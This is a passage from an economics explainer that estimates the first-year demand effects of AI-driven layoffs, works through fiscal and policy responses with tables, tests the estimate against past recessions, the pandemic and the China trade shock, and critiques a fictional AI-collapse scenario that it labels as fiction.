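Here r* is the neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The unemployment rate is u, and u* is the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. With r* at 1 percent, u* at 4.2 percent, inflation at 3.3 percent and unemployment at 4.0 percent, the rule gives a policy rate of about 5.4 percent, well above the actual one. If 5 million layoffs then raised unemployment to 6.9 percent, the answer would depend on the cause:

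| Cause of the added unemployment | u* | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely weak demand | 4.2% | Below zero |
| Half weak demand, half mismatch | about 5.7% | about 2.5% |
| Entirely mismatch | 7.1% | about 5.4% |

The Fed can observe unemployment but has to estimate u*. If it mistakes weak demand for a mismatch between workers and jobs, people stay out of work unnecessarily. The opposite mistake raises inflation, which the Fed can less easily risk when inflation is already 3.8 percent. Cook's argument would be weaker if automation were lowering prices, because the Fed could then cut rates and see whether hiring recovered.

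The neutral rate could change too. Barr expects AI investment to raise it and doubts that the boom will justify lower rates. Cook agrees that it may be higher for now, but thinks it could fall later if well-off people, who save more, receive a larger share of income. If the neutral rate falls by one percentage point, every rate in the table also falls by one point, which brings the Fed closer to zero.

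### A federal budget that depends on wages

In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes brought in about 51 percent of federal revenue, payroll taxes about 33 percent and corporate income tax about 9 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some individual income tax comes from dividends, capital gains and pensions, so wages produce less than the combined 84 percent from individual income and payroll taxes. If wages account for three fifths of individual income tax, they produce a little under two thirds of federal revenue.

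When employers automate jobs, governments collect less tax and more people claim benefits. In the middle case for 5 million workers, governments borrow $55 billion after collecting the extra tax on profits. For 20 million workers with only 10 percent of their income replaced, taxes on pay fall by $400 billion and benefits cost about $125 billion. New tax revenue, at four times the middle case's amount, offsets about $225 billion of this, leaving $300 billion to borrow. If output then fell by $875 billion, governments would also lose taxes on the incomes lost in later rounds, and their borrowing would rise to about $560 billion, almost a third of the 2025 federal deficit of $1.8 trillion.

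That borrowing supports demand in the first year. It need not push up interest rates if the owners who gain from automation save more and buy government bonds, but it adds to a federal debt that is already about as large as a year's GDP. Social Security is more exposed than the rest of the budget, because payroll taxes pay for most of it and its retirement fund is already on course to run short in the early 2030s.

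States have less room to borrow, since nearly all of them have to balance their operating budgets. If states lost $3,000 a year in taxes on each of 5 million displaced workers, they would be $15 billion short. Those without reserves would have to raise taxes or lay off some of their own employees. Cuts of $15 billion would lower output by about $22 billion, including the later rounds of lost spending.

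Bivens thinks a slump that began with AI would need the usual response to a recession, with lower interest rates and more federal support. He adds that US automatic stabilizers are weak and that the 2025 budget law weakened them further by cutting Medicaid and food assistance. EPI recommends that Congress send aid to struggling families.

### What proposed policies would do to demand

The effect of a payment on demand depends on who receives it and who pays for it. The table assumes that unemployed people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar, households in general 65 cents and owners 35 cents. A tenth of the spending goes to imports, and later rounds of spending multiply the rest by about 1.5. The table also assumes that the government borrows the money in every case except the dividend and the tax, and that the Fed doesn't respond. With inflation at 3.8 percent, though, the Fed might well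 raise rates and cancel part of the gain.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Change in GDP per dollar | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits | Up to $31 billion | +$1.10 | Within weeks, if a law is in place |
| Wage insurance covering half of the pay gap | Up to $50 billion | +$0.90 | After workers find new jobs |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month per adult | $3.2 trillion | +$0.90 | Weeks or months after a law |
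| Public fund dividend of $1,000 per resident | $340 billion | +$0.40 | After years of building up the fund |
| 3 percent tax on AI revenue | Raises $3 billion | −$0.50 until the government spends it | A year or more |

**Unemployment benefits** go to people who would otherwise cut their spending most, and they stop when those people find work. Another 26 weeks of benefits for the 2.5 million recipients in the example would raise output by about $33 billion, a little over a fifth of the fall in the high case. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed support that expands automatically when job losses pass a set threshold, which would remove the wait for Congress. The usual objection to longer benefits is that they lead some people to search less for work. A more serious objection here is that extending benefits doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job, because they receive none.

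**Wage insurance** replaces part of the lost income when someone takes a lower-paying job. If it covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $60,000 would receive $10,000 a year. It offsets some of the lasting loss that unemployment benefits don't cover, and it rewards people for going back to work quickly. But it adds little to demand in the first months and pays nothing to people who can't find a job.

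The United States has tried it on a small scale. Until 2022, a federal program for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. It excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so the worker in the example would not have qualified. In October 2025, Anthropic listed a version of trade adjustment assistance for AI displacement among its policy ideas. Under such a program, officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report those layoffs.

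**A basic income** would reach the graduate, the person working reduced hours and the café owner who lost customers, without anyone having to prove what caused the loss. If jobs never came back, it could become a permanent source of demand. The main objection is that paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million adults would cost the equivalent of more than 60 percent of federal revenue, and only about 2 percent of the money would go to the 5 million displaced workers. Borrowing all of it would add nearly $1.9 trillion to first-round demand, about 19 times the shortfall in the high case.

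A basic income could be much smaller if it only had to support demand. Paying each adult about $640 a year would make up the high case's $100 billion first-round shortfall, but would replace only 1 percent of a displaced worker's former take-home pay. Paying each displaced worker about $28,000 would support demand just as much at a lower total cost, and would replace almost half of that pay. The choice between them depends mostly on whose income the government wants to protect. A bill that Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced in 2025 would fund a three-year trial with about 10,000 recipients, too few to affect national demand.

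**A public fund** would own shares in companies and pay the returns to everyone, so a rising profit share would automatically raise ordinary households' income. Alaska has made payments from such a fund, built with oil money, since the 1980s, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Anthropic's list and OpenAI's paper both included national funds that would invest in AI. The table shows a smaller effect on GDP because private shareholders would otherwise have received each dollar and spent some of it.

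Getting the shares would be difficult, because the government would have to tax, borrow or require companies to hand them over. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion, about a fifth of all the stock that households own, to give every resident $1,000 a year. Payments could also shrink when people needed them most, as in Warsh's worst scenario, where layoffs rise as share prices fall.

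**Taxes on automation or computing** take money out of the economy until the government spends it. If a tax on owners paid for unemployment benefits, each dollar would add about 60 cents to GDP without any borrowing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI companies pay perhaps 3 percent of their revenue to the government. In the example, employers pay AI suppliers $100 billion, so a 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion. The tax would have to be 55 percent to cover the $55 billion of borrowing in the middle case.

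In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. The best argument for it comes from Falk and Tsoukalas, who say that each company ignores the sales other companies lose when it lays people off. The main objection is that nobody has a workable definition of a robot or an automated job, and a tax on computing would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs or discovers new drugs. Partly for this reason, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued for relying more on consumption taxes at first. Everyone who buys things would pay those taxes, including displaced workers.

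### The completed example

The last step adds the policy response to the first-year estimate. The policy lines include only new decisions, since the line with new jobs already includes existing unemployment benefits. The 25 percent tax line covers taxes on the displaced workers' own pay, and the multiplier accounts for taxes on the income that other people later lose or gain.

In the low case, demand rises and the Fed raises rates by one percentage point to contain inflation. In the high case, inflation keeps the Fed from cutting rates, Congress does nothing, and states cut their budgets. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

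| 5 million workers | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay lost | −400 | −400 |
| Taxes no longer due on it | +100 | +100 |
| Existing benefits and new jobs | +90 | +90 |
| **Disposable income lost** | **−210** | **−210** |
| Displaced workers' cut in spending (MPC of 0.4 or 0.9) | −84 | −189 |
| Part of the cut that falls on US output | −75 | −170 |
| Employers' savings that return as US demand | +240 | +70 |
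| **First-round effect** | **+165** | **−100** |
| After later rounds | +243 | −147 |
| State budget cuts, including later rounds | 0 | −22 |
| Change in interest rates | −80 | 0 |
| **Final change in GDP** | **about +160 (+0.5%)** | **about −170 (−0.5%)** |

Both columns assume that benefits and new jobs replace 30 percent of lost income. If they replaced only 10 percent, the high case would be a fall of about $240 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP. That is still less than the $400 billion in lost pay, and a one-point rate cut at the start of the year would reduce the fall by about $80 billion.

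For 20 million workers, the replacement share is 10 percent and the MPC is 0.9 in both cases. In the low case, the offsets are four times the middle ones, and the Fed cuts its rate to zero at the start of the year. In the high case, the Fed cuts too late in the year to make a difference. For comparison, the last column shows the smaller high case simply multiplied by four.

| 20 million workers | Low case | High case | Smaller high case × 4 |
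|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay lost | −1,600 | −1,600 | −1,600 |
| Taxes no longer due on it | +400 | +400 | +400 |
| Existing benefits and new jobs | +120 | +120 | +360 |
| **Disposable income lost** | **−1,080** | **−1,080** | **−840** |
| Displaced workers' cut in spending | −972 | −972 | −756 |
| Part of the cut that falls on US output | −875 | −875 | −680 |
| Employers' savings that return as US demand | +500 | +280 | +280 |
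| **First-round effect** | **−375** | **−595** | **−400** |
| After later rounds | −550 | −875 | −588 |
| State budget cuts, including later rounds | 0 | −88 | −88 |
| Change in interest rates | +320 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final change in GDP** | **about −230 (−0.7%)** | **about −965 (−2.9%)** | **about −680 (−2.1%)** |

The low case is sensitive to the MPC. With an MPC of 0.65 instead of 0.9, output would fall by only about $190 billion before the Fed acted, and the rate cuts would more than offset that. Both cases leave out the extra 13 to 20 weeks of benefits that most states would start paying, without a new law, if unemployment rose above 15 percent. An extra 13 weeks for 10 million people would reduce the fall in output by about $75 billion.

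Lost pay and the tax on it grow in exact proportion to the number of workers, but the replacement share doesn't, because there are too few job openings. The MPC and the multiplier may also rise. Employers' savings grow fourfold, but the demand they generate may not, because builders and power companies can't quadruple their work within a year.

The Fed can cut its interest rate by just under four points before reaching zero, which could raise output by about 1.9 percent after two years. That would offset the fall in output in any version of the 5 million example, but only part of a 2.9 percent fall. Congress would have to make up the rest. To reverse the larger high case within the first year with unemployment benefits alone, it would have to spend roughly $900 billion, which would take a law on the scale of the relief it passed in 2020.

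## Checking the estimate against past losses of income

In the completed example, automating 5 million jobs would change GDP in the first year by anywhere from a 0.5 percent fall to a 0.5 percent rise. No past event can confirm that range, because no country has automated so many jobs in a year. But we can use four past episodes to test individual steps of the calculation. They differ most in what happened to the money that workers stopped receiving.

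| Episode | Why people lost pay | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Recession of 2007 to 2009 | Businesses lost customers | Nobody earned it |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Businesses closed or customers stayed away | Nobody earned it, but the government sent households more than they had lost |
| Chinese imports, 1990s and 2000s | Buyers switched to foreign goods | Foreign producers, importers and American shoppers |
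| Postwar productivity gains | Employers needed fewer hours for the same output | Employers and their customers |

Only the last of these resembles the example, in which employers keep producing and have $400 billion a year to spend or pass on.

### Home values and jobs from 2007 to 2009

US employers cut 8.7 million jobs, or 6.3 percent of the total, between early 2008 and early 2010. The same share of today's jobs would be about 10 million, which is between the job losses in the two versions of the example. During the recession, from the end of 2007 to the middle of 2009, consumer spending fell by 2 to 3 percent after inflation and GDP fell by about 4 percent.

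GDP fell by more than the 2.9 percent in the high case for 20 million workers, but that doesn't show that the estimate is too low. Spending fell first, businesses then laid people off, and output fell along with employment. With automation, the layoffs come first, and employers keep the old output with a smaller payroll.

The recession does support subtracting the fall in taxes and the rise in benefits from lost pay before estimating the cut in spending. Employment income fell by about $300 billion in 2009, or 2 percent of GDP. But personal taxes fell by about $350 billion and government benefits rose by about $250 billion, partly because Congress cut taxes and extended unemployment insurance. Disposable income hardly changed. The high case in the example, in which Congress does nothing, is harsher than what happened in 2009.

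Spending fell anyway because households saved more. The saving rate rose from less than 4 percent of disposable income in 2007 to about 6 percent in 2009. The example's most optimistic assumption may be that people who keep their jobs don't save more. A rise of one percentage point in the saving rate today would cut consumer spending by about $240 billion, more than twice the first-round shortfall in the high case. In 2009, though, people saved more because they had lost housing wealth and couldn't borrow, as well as out of fear of layoffs, so automation wouldn't necessarily cause the same response.

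In *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump*, Mian, Rao and Sufi (2013) compared places where home prices collapsed with places where they held up. They found that each dollar of lost housing wealth lowered spending by 5 to 7 cents, with larger cuts where households were poorer or deeper in debt. The Fed economists' figure for housing is similar, at about 5 cents. American homes lost roughly $5 trillion to $6 trillion in value, which implies a spending cut of $250 billion to $420 billion. Neither per-dollar figure applies to lost pay. At 6 cents per dollar, the displaced workers' $210 billion income loss would lower their spending by only $13 billion, compared with the estimate of $84 billion to $189 billion.

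To test whether those spending cuts put other people out of work, Mian and Sufi (2012), in *What Explains High Unemployment?*, compared local businesses with factories that sell to the whole country, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues later did for stock wealth. If households in a county cut back, its restaurants should lose more jobs than restaurants elsewhere, but its factories shouldn't lose more than factories elsewhere. If the jobs were instead lost because the county's workers lacked the right skills or its banks had stopped lending, its factories should also lose more. Between 2007 and 2009, restaurant and retail jobs fell most in the counties with the most indebted households, while factory jobs fell about equally everywhere.

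This is good evidence that lower sales lead to further layoffs, but the size of the effect is less certain. Mian and Sufi blame weak demand for almost 4 million lost jobs, or 65 percent of the losses in their data. Comparing counties can't measure losses that hit every county equally, so to get a national total they had to assume how households divide their spending between local and national products.

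Economists also disagree about the role of debt. Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?* describes work by Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Gianluca Violante, who found that debt had little separate effect on spending once they accounted for the fall in home prices. The disagreement matters for explaining the recession, but less for the example, because restaurants lose sales either way.

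The recession also provides a rough check on the number of further layoffs. By mid-2009 employment had fallen by 5.4 percent, somewhat more than GDP. At that ratio, the $147 billion fall in output in the high case would eliminate about 1 million jobs instead of 700,000. Ordinary productivity growth over those 18 months explains some of the difference, so the true figure is probably between the two.

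### When 20 million jobs disappeared in a month

In April 2020, US employers cut over 20 million jobs, about as many as in the larger version of the example. Yet disposable income rose by 12.9 percent that month, according to the first official estimate. The federal government was sending most adults up to $1,200 and adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Consumer spending still fell by 13.6 percent, and households saved a third of their disposable income.

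Lost income can't explain the fall in spending at the start of the pandemic. In *Initial Impacts of the Pandemic on Consumer Behavior*, Cox, Ganong and colleagues (2020) found that card and cash spending by about 5 million Chase customers dropped by over 35 percent within a few weeks in March. National spending fell by less because it includes rent and other spending that barely changed. All income groups cut back sharply, the top quarter slightly more than the rest. Restaurants, hotels and clothing stores lost the most. Households more exposed to layoffs cut their spending by less than others.

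After the relief payments began in mid-April, low-income households' spending recovered much faster than that of high-income households, although total spending was still about 15 percent below its 2019 level at the end of May. By then, bank balances were 36 percent higher than a year earlier. High-income households had added the most dollars, but lower-income households' share of the increase was larger than their usual share of balances. States were reopening at about the same time, and the researchers could not yet see how each household's income had changed, so they called this evidence suggestive.

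During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who kept their jobs cut their spending, and other people lost their jobs as a result. *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) traced this using data from private companies. Affluent households stopped going out, and Chetty and colleagues reported in an early summary that businesses in the richest neighborhoods lost more than half of their revenue. Those businesses then laid off mostly low-wage workers. High-income households accounted for two thirds of the fall in card spending through May, according to Equitable Growth's *New research finds enhanced U.S. social insurance will be necessary*.

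This supports including later rounds of layoffs in the example, and it shows who could be hurt if AI replaced well-paid office workers. Total consumer spending had fully recovered by December 2021, but fewer people held low-wage jobs in the areas that had been hit hardest.

The relief payments raised spending modestly per dollar. Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2023), in *Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments*, found that households spent about 14 cents of each dollar in the first week and 25 to 30 cents within three months. Later rounds raised spending by much less, especially among high-income households. These figures are below even the example's lowest MPC of 0.4, but they come from one-time payments to a broad group, many of whom had lost no income.

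The end of the $600 supplement is a better guide to how displaced workers behave. After the supplement expired in late July 2020, unemployed Chase customers cut their spending by 14 percent in August and used up about two thirds of the extra savings they had built up since the spring. Their spending followed their benefits closely, as in the bank-account studies of ordinary unemployment.

A similar supplement, added to today's average benefit of about $481 a week, would give the $80,000 worker in the example $1,081 a week, or 94 percent of former take-home pay before any tax on the benefits. Paying it to 2.5 million recipients for 26 weeks would cost $39 billion and reduce the loss of disposable income from $210 billion to $171 billion. The income replacement share is therefore partly a political choice. In 2020, Congress raised it above 100 percent for many workers within weeks.

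It is hard to learn more than that from the pandemic because so many services were closed. A waiter with a relief check couldn't spend it at a restaurant that had shut, so the payments raised spending less than they might in an automation slump, when everything would be open. Harvard Magazine's *The Pandemic's Economic Fallout* reports that the checks supported low incomes but did little for businesses that depend on customers coming in. Demand returned faster than supply, and the payments, shortages and energy prices all contributed to inflation, which peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

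### Towns that lost factories to Chinese imports

China became the world's leading exporter of manufactured goods after the United States granted it permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Whole American industries, including textiles and furniture, came under pressure, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) describe in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*.

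These three economists had spent over a decade comparing commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. A zone full of furniture makers faced much more Chinese competition than one full of hospitals. To separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to predict how much competition each zone would face.

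*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) follows the zones to 2019, nine years after the growth in import competition leveled off. Competition from China lowered the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, which is 55 percent of the total decline. Autor and colleagues estimate that total employment was still down by 86 for every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, so other local employers had replaced very few of them.

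Income per person was also still lower in 2019. Government benefits rose only modestly, and most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which aren't designed to replace lost wages. Bertrand (2021) points out in *Comments and Discussion* that people largely didn't move to places with more jobs, although economists had expected them to.

Low-wage workers lost more of their earnings than others. The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), a podcast from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes the 6 million workers who were most exposed in 1991, about 60 percent of whom had no education beyond high school. The group's chief economist, Adam Ozimek, says many of the best-paid also lost their jobs but moved to other industries or cities and had no lasting loss of earnings. The lowest-paid third often moved to another factory that faced the same competition.

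Later research by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two coauthors found that the number of jobs in the exposed places eventually recovered, but few of the new jobs went to the former factory workers. Employers in health care, education, retail and hospitality mostly hired people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, along with immigrants. A town's employment can therefore recover while the people who lost their jobs are no better off.

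This episode is a reason to correct the income replacement share for later years. In the example's better outcome for the second year, all 5 million workers are back in jobs that pay 25 percent less, and together they lose $75 billion in take-home pay. If a fifth of them never worked again and the rest took the lower-paid jobs, the loss would be $120 billion, and it would continue for as long as they would otherwise have worked.

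### Why a local slump need not become a national one

It would be a mistake to scale up the losses in furniture towns to the whole country, because comparing towns leaves out effects that all of them share. Suppose imports eliminate 1,000 jobs in one town and none in another, while cheaper goods and lower interest rates add 400 jobs in each. The first town loses 600 jobs overall and the second gains 400. Comparing them gives the correct local effect of imports, a loss of 1,000 jobs, but the two towns together have lost only 200. If cheaper goods and lower interest rates had added 600 jobs in each town, the comparison would still show a loss of 1,000, even though the two towns together would have gained 200.

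When a factory closes, its town has no central bank to cut interest rates. Shoppers who save money on imported furniture live all over the country, so when they spend those savings, most of the jobs they create are outside the town. National unemployment was below 5 percent in 2006 and 2007, when imports from China were still growing fast. Gordon Hanson himself has said that nothing in the 2021 paper challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP, according to Autor and colleagues' summary of the paper. AEI's *You Autor Know* goes further and argues that people have widely misunderstood this research.

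The losses were also small relative to the national job market. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition caused the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 200,000 a year, and employers lay off eight times that many people in an ordinary month.

Still, the national offset was neither automatic nor complete. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China shock*, found that the expected job gains in other industries had yet to appear. A housing boom helped keep unemployment low before 2007, but it ended in the recession. Autor and colleagues found that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of the zones, even with generous estimates of what consumers gained from cheaper goods.

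Ozimek thinks economists are now too pessimistic about AI because they failed to foresee how badly the China shock would hurt some towns. He argues that the shock hurt less educated workers in places with few graduates, while Raleigh and San Jose, which were also among the most exposed, did fine. AI mostly affects educated workers, who have usually been better at changing jobs. But educated workers recovered from the China shock by moving into other skilled work, and they will have fewer such jobs to move to if AI reduces hiring in law, accounting and programming at the same time.

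Imports also sent production and part of the income abroad. An American firm that automates keeps producing in the United States, so more of the lost pay should return as US demand. But 5 million layoffs in a year would come about 25 times as fast as the job losses from Chinese competition did.

### What happened to hours after past productivity gains

The example assumes that output stays the same at first when employers replace workers. *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004) tested what happens to output and work when technology improves.

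Basu and colleagues first had to measure technology. The usual measure, total factor productivity, is the growth in output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. It rises in booms, even if technology hasn't changed, because people work harder and machines run longer. They removed this effect by treating longer hours per worker as a sign that everyone was working harder. They did this for 29 industries from 1949 to 1996 and combined the results.

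Adding up their yearly estimates gives the following effects of a 1 percent improvement in technology.

| | Same year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0% | +1.2% | +1.7% |
| Hours worked | −0.6% | about 0% | +0.5% |
| Business investment | −1.1% | about 0% | +1.6% |
| Home building and purchases of durable goods | +1.3% | +4.1% | +4.0% |

In the first year, firms produced the same amount with fewer hours. Basu and colleagues think this happened mainly because prices are slow to change. A firm that can make its goods more cheaply but hasn't yet cut its prices sells about as much as before, so it needs fewer workers and less new equipment. Once prices fall, customers buy more and firms hire again. Domenico Marchetti and Francesco Nucci supported this explanation with a study of Italian companies, which found that better technology reduced hours only at firms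 that rarely changed their prices.

This is the best support for the example's starting point and for delaying the benefits of lower prices. But it casts doubt on the low case, which assumes that firms respond to higher profits by buying an extra $50 billion of buildings, equipment and software in the first year. A 1.1 percent fall in business investment from its current level would be a cut of about $50 billion. Replacing the assumed increase with that cut would lower the low case's first-round rise in demand from $165 billion to $65 billion.

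AI could be different because firms can't use it without data centers, so some of the investment has to come first. But much of that spending may go to foreign producers, judging by the earlier import figures.

In these data, households offset the fall in business investment. A 1.3 percent rise in home building and durable goods purchases would add about $45 billion today. Households bought more partly because they expected higher incomes and partly because the Fed's interest rate fell by about a percentage point in the year that technology improved. With inflation at 3.8 percent, the Fed may not be able to make such a cut now. Even that cut seems to have been too small, since prices fell by about 1 percent within two years, and Basu and colleagues argue that an ideal policy would have kept them steady.

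The size of the example also limits the comparison. Five million workers are about 3 percent of employed Americans. At the rate in the table, technology would have to improve by about 5 percent in a year to reduce hours by 3 percent. In a typical year between 1949 and 1996, technology growth was within about 1.5 points of its average, so the data contain no comparable improvement.

### Studies that find hours rising

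Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson used an earlier version of the same technology series in *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* and concluded that hours rise rather than fall. Much of the dispute is about whether to analyze the level or the growth of hours per person. Fernald showed in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements* that this choice matters in the standard statistical model mainly because productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1990s. Once he allowed for those changes, hours fell sharply with either method.

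Recent decades pose a more serious challenge. Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2024), in *The Changing Nature of Technology Shocks*, divided the postwar period at 1984 and found that hours fell after improvements in technology in the earlier years, but that in the later years hours rose and unemployment fell. In their model, the change comes partly from the Fed responding more strongly to inflation, and partly from firms hiring to build up knowledge that had become more lasting. Basu and colleagues had already found a smaller fall in hours after 1979, though the difference between the periods could have been due to chance.

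The two studies may also be measuring different stages of the same process. Basu and colleagues look at the year in which productivity rises. In Görtz and colleagues' data, consumption and share prices rise well before productivity, which takes almost three years to improve noticeably. The AI boom so far looks similar, with high share prices and heavy investment but little displacement. A rise in hours at this stage wouldn't show what happens when employers start replacing people in large numbers. But the early rise in consumption and share prices supports the earlier warning that shareholders may do much of their extra spending before the layoffs.

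The effect also depends on the kind of technology. Alexopoulos (2011), in *Read All about It!! What Happens Following a Technology Shock?*, dated new technologies by when books about them appeared, and found that investment rose afterward and labor rose a little. Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2013), in *Sector-Specific Technical Change*, found that better technology for making investment goods sharply reduced hours, investment and output, while better technology for making consumer goods generally raised them. One possible reason is that firms put off buying equipment that is about to get cheaper. AI could be either kind of technology, since it could lower the cost of software for businesses or insurance for consumers.

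Postwar technology both replaced workers and made them more productive, so even a perfect estimate of its average effect could be too optimistic about automation that only replaces them. The studies agree more about output, which eventually rises, than about what happens to work in the meantime. In the example, a first-year fall in hours is therefore plausible and a fall in output is less so, provided that prices and interest rates can adjust.

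### Whether recessions speed up automation

History suggests that more jobs are automated when sales fall, but the multiplier in the example treats the number as fixed. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs that earlier waves of automation threatened. The share of Americans who held such jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88 percent of that decline happened during recessions or in the months just before or after them. The three recessions themselves lasted 34 months, about a tenth of the period.

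The timing alone doesn't prove that recessions cause automation, because employers cut all kinds of jobs when sales fall. Stronger evidence comes from job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* compared cities that the 2007 to 2009 recession hit hard with those it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised skill requirements more, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015.

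Firms that raised their hiring requirements early in the recovery largely kept them in place after hiring picked up, which suggests they weren't simply taking advantage of a large pool of applicants. According to Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, publicly traded firms that raised their requirements more also increased their capital more. The changes were greatest in routine office occupations, which AI also affects.

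National data are less clear. Basu and colleagues found no sign that a weak year led to better technology in the next one, but their data end in 1996, before most of the recoveries the other researchers studied.

These findings are evidence that β, the strength of firms' response to weak sales in Chen's model, is above zero, but they don't show how large it is. The recession of 2007 to 2009 was about eight times as deep as the 0.5 percent fall in the example's high case, and it didn't set off an endless cycle of automation and layoffs. But NPR points out that competition among AI companies could lower both their prices and their profits. A fall in AI share prices could then start a recession just as the technology became cheaper for everyone else.

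Recessions may change when employers automate without changing how many jobs they eventually automate, but the timing would still affect the estimate. Hershbein and Kahn point out that workers have more trouble adjusting when many of them find their skills outdated at once. If a recession concentrates 5 million layoffs in one year instead of five, much more pay is missing at any one time, and the workers have to look for new jobs when few businesses are hiring.

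## Judging a published forecast of collapsing demand

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the fictional scenario that introduced "Ghost GDP", describes recession and automation feeding on each other without limit. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, looking back on two years of collapse. Citrini and its co-author, Alap Shah, call it "a scenario, not a prediction", and they made up its news headlines, including ones credited to Bloomberg and Reuters. It still contains enough figures to work through the steps of the estimate.

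### The chain of events

Citrini Research describes a loop with "no natural brake". In its scenario, AI agents become good enough for companies to replace office workers, and the companies spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers buy less, so businesses lose sales and try to protect their profits with more AI and more layoffs.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Companies start replacing office workers, and profits and share prices rise |
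| October 2026 | The S&P 500 nears 8,000 while job openings fall |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession, after two quarters of falling GDP |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, and software companies start to default on loans |
| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak |

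In the forecast, the labor share also falls from 56 percent of GDP in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. "Ghost GDP" is output that never circulates, such as the output of a cluster of computer chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 Manhattan office workers but buys nothing.

In Citrini Research's (2026) forecast, the trouble has reached mortgages by 2028. Homeowners who lost well-paid jobs have drained their savings to keep up their payments, and San Francisco home prices have fallen 11 percent in a year. The firm asks whether the country's $13 trillion of mortgages is still safe.

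By the scenario's own figures, most of the mortgage debt would be repaid. Its typical borrower put 20 percent down, so the buyer of a $500,000 home borrowed $400,000. After an 11 percent fall, the home is worth $445,000, so an owner who can't make the payments can sell, pay the selling costs and still repay the loan. Defaults would cost lenders much more if prices fell by 20 percent or more, which could happen if many owners had to sell at once. Citrini acknowledges that late payments are still well below 2008 levels.

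Share prices fell in the days after publication. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a post in a personal newsletter, reports that the scenario "helped trigger" selling on Monday, February 23, and that IBM fell about 13 percent that day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests more cautiously that fiction may have "partly caused" the week's dip. Neither separates the scenario's effect from the effect of other news.

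### Layoffs and the labor share

Unemployment of 10.2 percent would mean about 10.7 million more people out of work than in November 2026. That is roughly midway between the two versions of the running example. At $80,000 each, they would lose about $850 billion a year in pay. Some of them would have lost their jobs because of weak sales, not directly because of AI.

Citrini doesn't specify which measure of the labor share it uses. It puts the share at 64 percent of GDP in 1974, but employees' share of gross domestic income was only 58 percent in 1980. The figures look more like the BLS measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, about 76 percent of GDP. If so, a 10-point fall is only 7.6 percent of GDP, or $2.5 trillion a year at today's prices.

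The BLS measure had already fallen to 52.8 percent by the second quarter of 2026, without a recession. The remaining drop to 46 percent would move about $1.7 trillion a year away from workers, slightly more than the $1.6 trillion in the larger version of the example.

If the unemployed had earned $80,000 each, the layoffs would account for half of the $1.7 trillion. The other half would have to come from people who still had jobs earning about $5,500 less each. Layoffs could also account for the full amount if the unemployed had earned about $160,000 on average. The scenario includes both layoffs of well-paid workers and falling wages, so its unemployment rate and labor share can be consistent with each other.

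They also fit with a recession. In the larger version of the example, GDP falls by 0.7 to 2.9 percent in the first year. The scenario also includes a 38 percent fall in share prices, which the example leaves out. Households own about $40 trillion of stock, so they would lose about $15 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 to 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion to $490 billion less, or about 0.9 to 1.5 percent of GDP. The later rounds of layoffs would reduce spending further.

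If that many people lost their jobs and share prices fell that far, a serious recession would be a reasonable forecast. It is harder to believe that the layoffs would happen so quickly, that spending would respond so strongly and that nothing would slow the process.

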